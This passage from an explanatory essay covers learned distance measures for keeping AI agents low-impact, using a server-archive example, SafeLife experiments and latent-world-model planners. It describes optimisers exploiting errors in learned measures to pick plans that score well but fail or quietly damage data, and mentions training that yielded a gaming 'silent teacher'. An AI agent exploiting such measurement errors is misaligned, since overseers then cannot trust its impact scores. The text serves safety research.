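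A computer can reach the same answer by starting from d = 0 and applying the formula repeatedly, which gives 1, 1.36, 1.49, and so on. If instead the server never fails while up and nobody can repair it once down, W equals d, and the distance rises to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. So the metric distinguishes a temporary failure from a permanent one without anyone listing which changes are reversible.

*DeepMDP* (2019) notes that when the metric covers all the agent's possible actions, the distance between two states is an upper limit on how much their best achievable total rewards can differ. But calculating the metric exactly requires a table of all states, which *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers impractical for large problems. The version for a fixed policy is much easier to approximate but applies only to that policy.

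The dependence on reward matters more for side effects. Suppose the server agent earns 1 if 100 GB are free at six o'clock and 0 otherwise. Plans A and B then lead to the same rewards, so the distance between their futures is zero. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), which applies these metrics to language-model agents, describes close states as having similar reward sequences "regardless of how different they appear in observation space". That helps an agent recognise two situations that call for the same action, but a low-impact agent needs to notice differences that don't affect its reward.

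The designer could add 0.01 to the reward for every hour the archive is readable. Permanently losing the archive would then have a distance of 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. But this requires the designer to name the archive and choose its weight, which a learned distance was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Asking a language model how unusual a future is

A language model is trained on a lot of text about servers, so its predictions may reflect that research data without a copy is precious. We could use this by describing a future in words and checking the probability the model assigns to that description. A low probability would then mean an unusual future.

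This has the same problem as the sequence of coin tosses. Suppose a report on an ordinary evening contains 100 details, each with a probability of 90 percent given the ones before. The whole report then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A one-line report of a fire might have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the ordinary evening would count as more unusual than the fire.

Averaging over the details removes the effect of length but gives a single rare event little weight. If the loss of the archive, at 1 in 10,000, replaces one of the 100 ordinary details, the average surprise per detail (the negative logarithm of its probability) is 0.20. A harmless but slightly livelier evening, with 100 details of 80 percent each, averages 0.22, so this measure rates it as less typical than the evening when the archive is lost.

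The designer could instead ask the model directly, "How unusual is this future, from 0 to 10?" The model can then pick out the one line that matters, but it has only the description to go on, so a misleading description can hide the loss. A future can also be unusual without being harmful, like the first successful run of a new simulation, or harmful without being unusual, like the loss of old data in a department that throws it away every summer.

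Direct questions work best when the model has few options to compare. Overman and Bayati tested their oversight method in text adventures, where small language models judged only the actions that the game offered at each step. An agent that writes its own plans can also choose plans whose descriptions happen to get a low score.

### One learned number in SafeLife

A learned summary can still reduce side effects in a fairly complicated world. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. They used a single auxiliary goal that no person had chosen.

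Their test was SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells earn nothing, and the agent can destroy them on its way. A score hidden from the agent compares the green cells at the end with those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. As a rule of thumb, disturbing one green pattern adds 4 points to this score.

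Training had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained an encoder to compress what it saw into a single number.
2. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how high the agent could drive that number from any situation.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task, with a gradually increasing penalty for changing that ability.

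Turner and colleagues compared this agent with an otherwise similar one without a penalty. They also trained an agent with a simple hand-written penalty, roughly the number of cells that differed from the starting state.

| Task | AUP: side effects, compared with no penalty | AUP: reward, compared with no penalty | Hand-written penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
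| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The hand-written penalty protected the green cells better in two of the static tasks, but it was useless once new cells kept appearing. It used the starting state as its reference, so it also counted changes the agent hadn't caused, whereas AUP compared each action with doing nothing. Because of this difference, the failure doesn't show that learned measures are better.

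Training the encoder seemed to matter. When the researchers replaced its output with a random combination of what the agent saw, side effects fell by 48 percent in the task with random cells, but much less in the others. The benefit also varied between runs. In later tests on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, instead of 28 percent. With a much larger penalty, the agent stopped moving.

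The penalty survived millions of training steps, which is encouraging because that is a real amount of search pressure. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single goal is enough because abilities tend to rise and fall together, which would also explain why random goals worked in the gridworlds. But the main tests used the same levels as the training, and green patterns were everywhere in them. On the server, a single number learned from ordinary days would probably track how full the disk is. The archive never changes on an ordinary day, so the encoder would be unlikely to learn to represent it.

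### Learned distances in planning

In 2026, several groups tested embedding distances on simulated robots and mazes. The agent receives a picture of its goal, and a world model predicts the embedding that each sequence of actions would lead to. A planner then searches for the sequence whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's. A low-impact agent could use the same calculation with the reference future in place of the goal, so these experiments show what happens when a planner relies on such a distance.

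*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) uses a toy world in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. The table compares the true distance between two positions with the average distance between their embeddings.

| True distance | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The embedding distance rises, levels off and then falls as the true distance to the goal grows, so a planner can improve its score by moving away from the goal. The planner reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away and 26 percent of those 100 steps away. A simple linear formula could recover the dot's position from the embedding almost perfectly, but the distance between embeddings reflected the position poorly.

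Singh replaced the embedding distance with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two frames, and success on the distant goals rose to 98 percent. The learned estimate was 24 percent higher for positions on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant positions in the same room, while the embedding distance was 4 percent lower. But with another trained version of the model, the planner reached only 34 percent of the goals using the learned estimate, compared with 70 percent using a plain distance between recovered positions. That model's predictions were less accurate, so the planner applied the learned estimate to predicted frames that looked unlike real ones. These results come from one toy world, with one training run per model.

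*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prediction errors caused the planning failures by replacing the world model with an exact simulator and keeping the embedding distance. For goals 75 steps away in the two-room world, success fell from 24 to 19 percent, so the distance itself was misleading. Measuring distance along chains of neighbouring embeddings instead raised success to 94 percent with the learned model and 100 percent with the simulator.

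The chains work because short distances are far more reliable than long ones. Embedding distance ranked positions within 12 pixels of one goal almost correctly (rank correlation 0.91), but over the whole space the correlation was −0.17. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) linked similar frames in a maze, checked all 994,834 links, and found that none crossed a wall. In navigation tasks, when the goal was six links away, embedding distance was barely better than chance at picking the better of two moves.

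This supports the idea of a local distance, but Sakib and colleagues also found a fault that remains at short range. In nine tasks with a robot arm, moving only the hand by 5 cm changed the distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object in the wrong place. The arm fills more of the picture than the object does. With exact simulation, the planner solved none of 72 episodes when it aimed at the final picture, because it matched the arm but not the object. It solved 65 when it aimed at a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, where matching the arm also moved the object.

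On the server, the 40,000 cache files correspond to the arm and the archive to the object. Staying near the reference future doesn't change the relative sizes of the cache files and the archive in the embedding. You et al. point out a related limit for robots, where a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the gripper holding the cube can lift it. Two futures of the server may likewise differ only in the small key file that the staff need to read the backups. A distance that is accurate about most things near the reference could still fail to distinguish these futures.

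### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a learned distance is correct for all but one plan in a million, and that this one plan destroys the archive but gets a distance near zero. A designer who tests the distance on 10,000 random plans has a 99 percent chance of finding no mistake. If ε is the share of such plans and the agent considers *n* random plans, the chance that at least one of them is among the candidates is

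1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The chance that the plan is among the candidates is 0.0004 percent with four candidates, 63 percent with a million, and more than 99.99 percent with ten million. If it is among them, an agent that picks the plan with the lowest distance will choose it.

Small errors cause trouble too. Suppose every candidate has a true distance of 50, and the measured distances vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of four measurements will be about 40 on average. The lowest of a million will be about 1, so the agent will report a plan that seems almost identical to doing nothing. That plan's true distance is still 50, and the agent chose it because its distance was underestimated the most.

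Real planners can find errors faster than this, because they don't draw plans independently. A common method starts with 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted distance, draws 300 new ones that resemble those, and repeats this 30 times. If an error makes one plan look good, the next round contains more plans like it. Pham and Bera (2026) explain in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that optimisation concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data and so barely affect an average over that data.

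Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round. In one task, where the agent must pass through a door in a wall, the plan succeeded in 56 percent of cases after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling over the 30 rounds. The planner had replaced good plans with worse ones that scored better, which Tian and colleagues compare to adversarial images.

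The planner in this task was exploiting errors in the world model's predictions. These errors came from a small flaw in the training data, where the stored positions changed by only half the distance the agent moved in the pictures. The model had still passed its ordinary accuracy test. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate rose to 82 percent.

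Search doesn't always do this much damage. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8 percent. They don't claim to predict which group a new planner will fall into, and recommend running the test on about 50 problems first. For a server, the test would have to run on a copy of the machine, where failures do no harm.

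Several measures of how unusual a predicted future was did little better than chance at telling failed plans from successful ones, because the search had already selected predictions that looked right. A language model that rates the same predictions could fail for the same reason. Checking the planned movements against the predicted states did help. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the movements between two successive predicted states, and penalised plans that called for different ones. Success in the door task rose from 39 to 76 percent without any correction of the data.

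Training can exert the same kind of pressure as planning. In the chat experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each training step moved towards whatever scored slightly better, which led to the silent teacher without anyone deliberately searching for it.

### Three written plans or any possible script

Suppose the administrator writes down plans A, B and C, and the agent only has to rank them. A learned distance could estimate, from nightly records, how long the server needs to return to normal. Caches disappeared and came back on many of the recorded nights, so plan A gets a distance of a few hours. The estimate for plan B is a guess, because the records include no case of a deleted archive coming back. With only three plans, the administrator can spot the guess and correct it.

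However, the distance must measure how hard it is to return to the earlier state. Singh's estimate is the same in both directions, and the chains that You and colleagues use have no direction either. If the records include a single deletion of an archive, such a distance could place the server without the archive one step from the server with it, even if the archive can't be restored.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) shows how useful an imperfect distance can be when there are few candidates. A robot control system trained on demonstrations succeeded on its own in 65 percent of attempts across 16 tasks. When it proposed eight actions each time and a world model chose the one that seemed best, success rose to 77 percent. The control system might have taken any of the eight actions anyway, so a wrong choice did little harm.

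Now suppose the agent may write any script of 20 commands, choosing from 100 commands at each step, which gives 10⁴⁰ possible scripts. One of them rounds every measurement in the archive to two digits, which shrinks the archive from 120 GB to 20 GB and frees the required space. The archive keeps its name and folder and still opens, and every service keeps running. In the file listings and service logs, this script changes only one number, while plan A removes 40,000 entries. If the encoder was trained on those records, the script therefore leads to the closest acceptable future, although ten years of measurements have lost most of their value.

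A designer can reduce the pressure by letting a trusted source propose a handful of plans and using the learned distance only to rank or veto them. It also helps to test the winning plan with a measure the search did not use, such as trying to repeat an old analysis from the archive. Stopping the search early is a weaker remedy. In the door task, even the best stopping point gave 56 percent, compared with 76 percent for the check on movements.

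The number of proposals can understate how much search took place. If a language model was trained with a reward for low learned distance and then proposes eight plans, most of the search happened during training. Some tasks also have no ordinary plans to propose. To copy a strawberry cell by cell, an agent would have to search widely among futures that no records cover, where a learned distance has the least evidence to support it.
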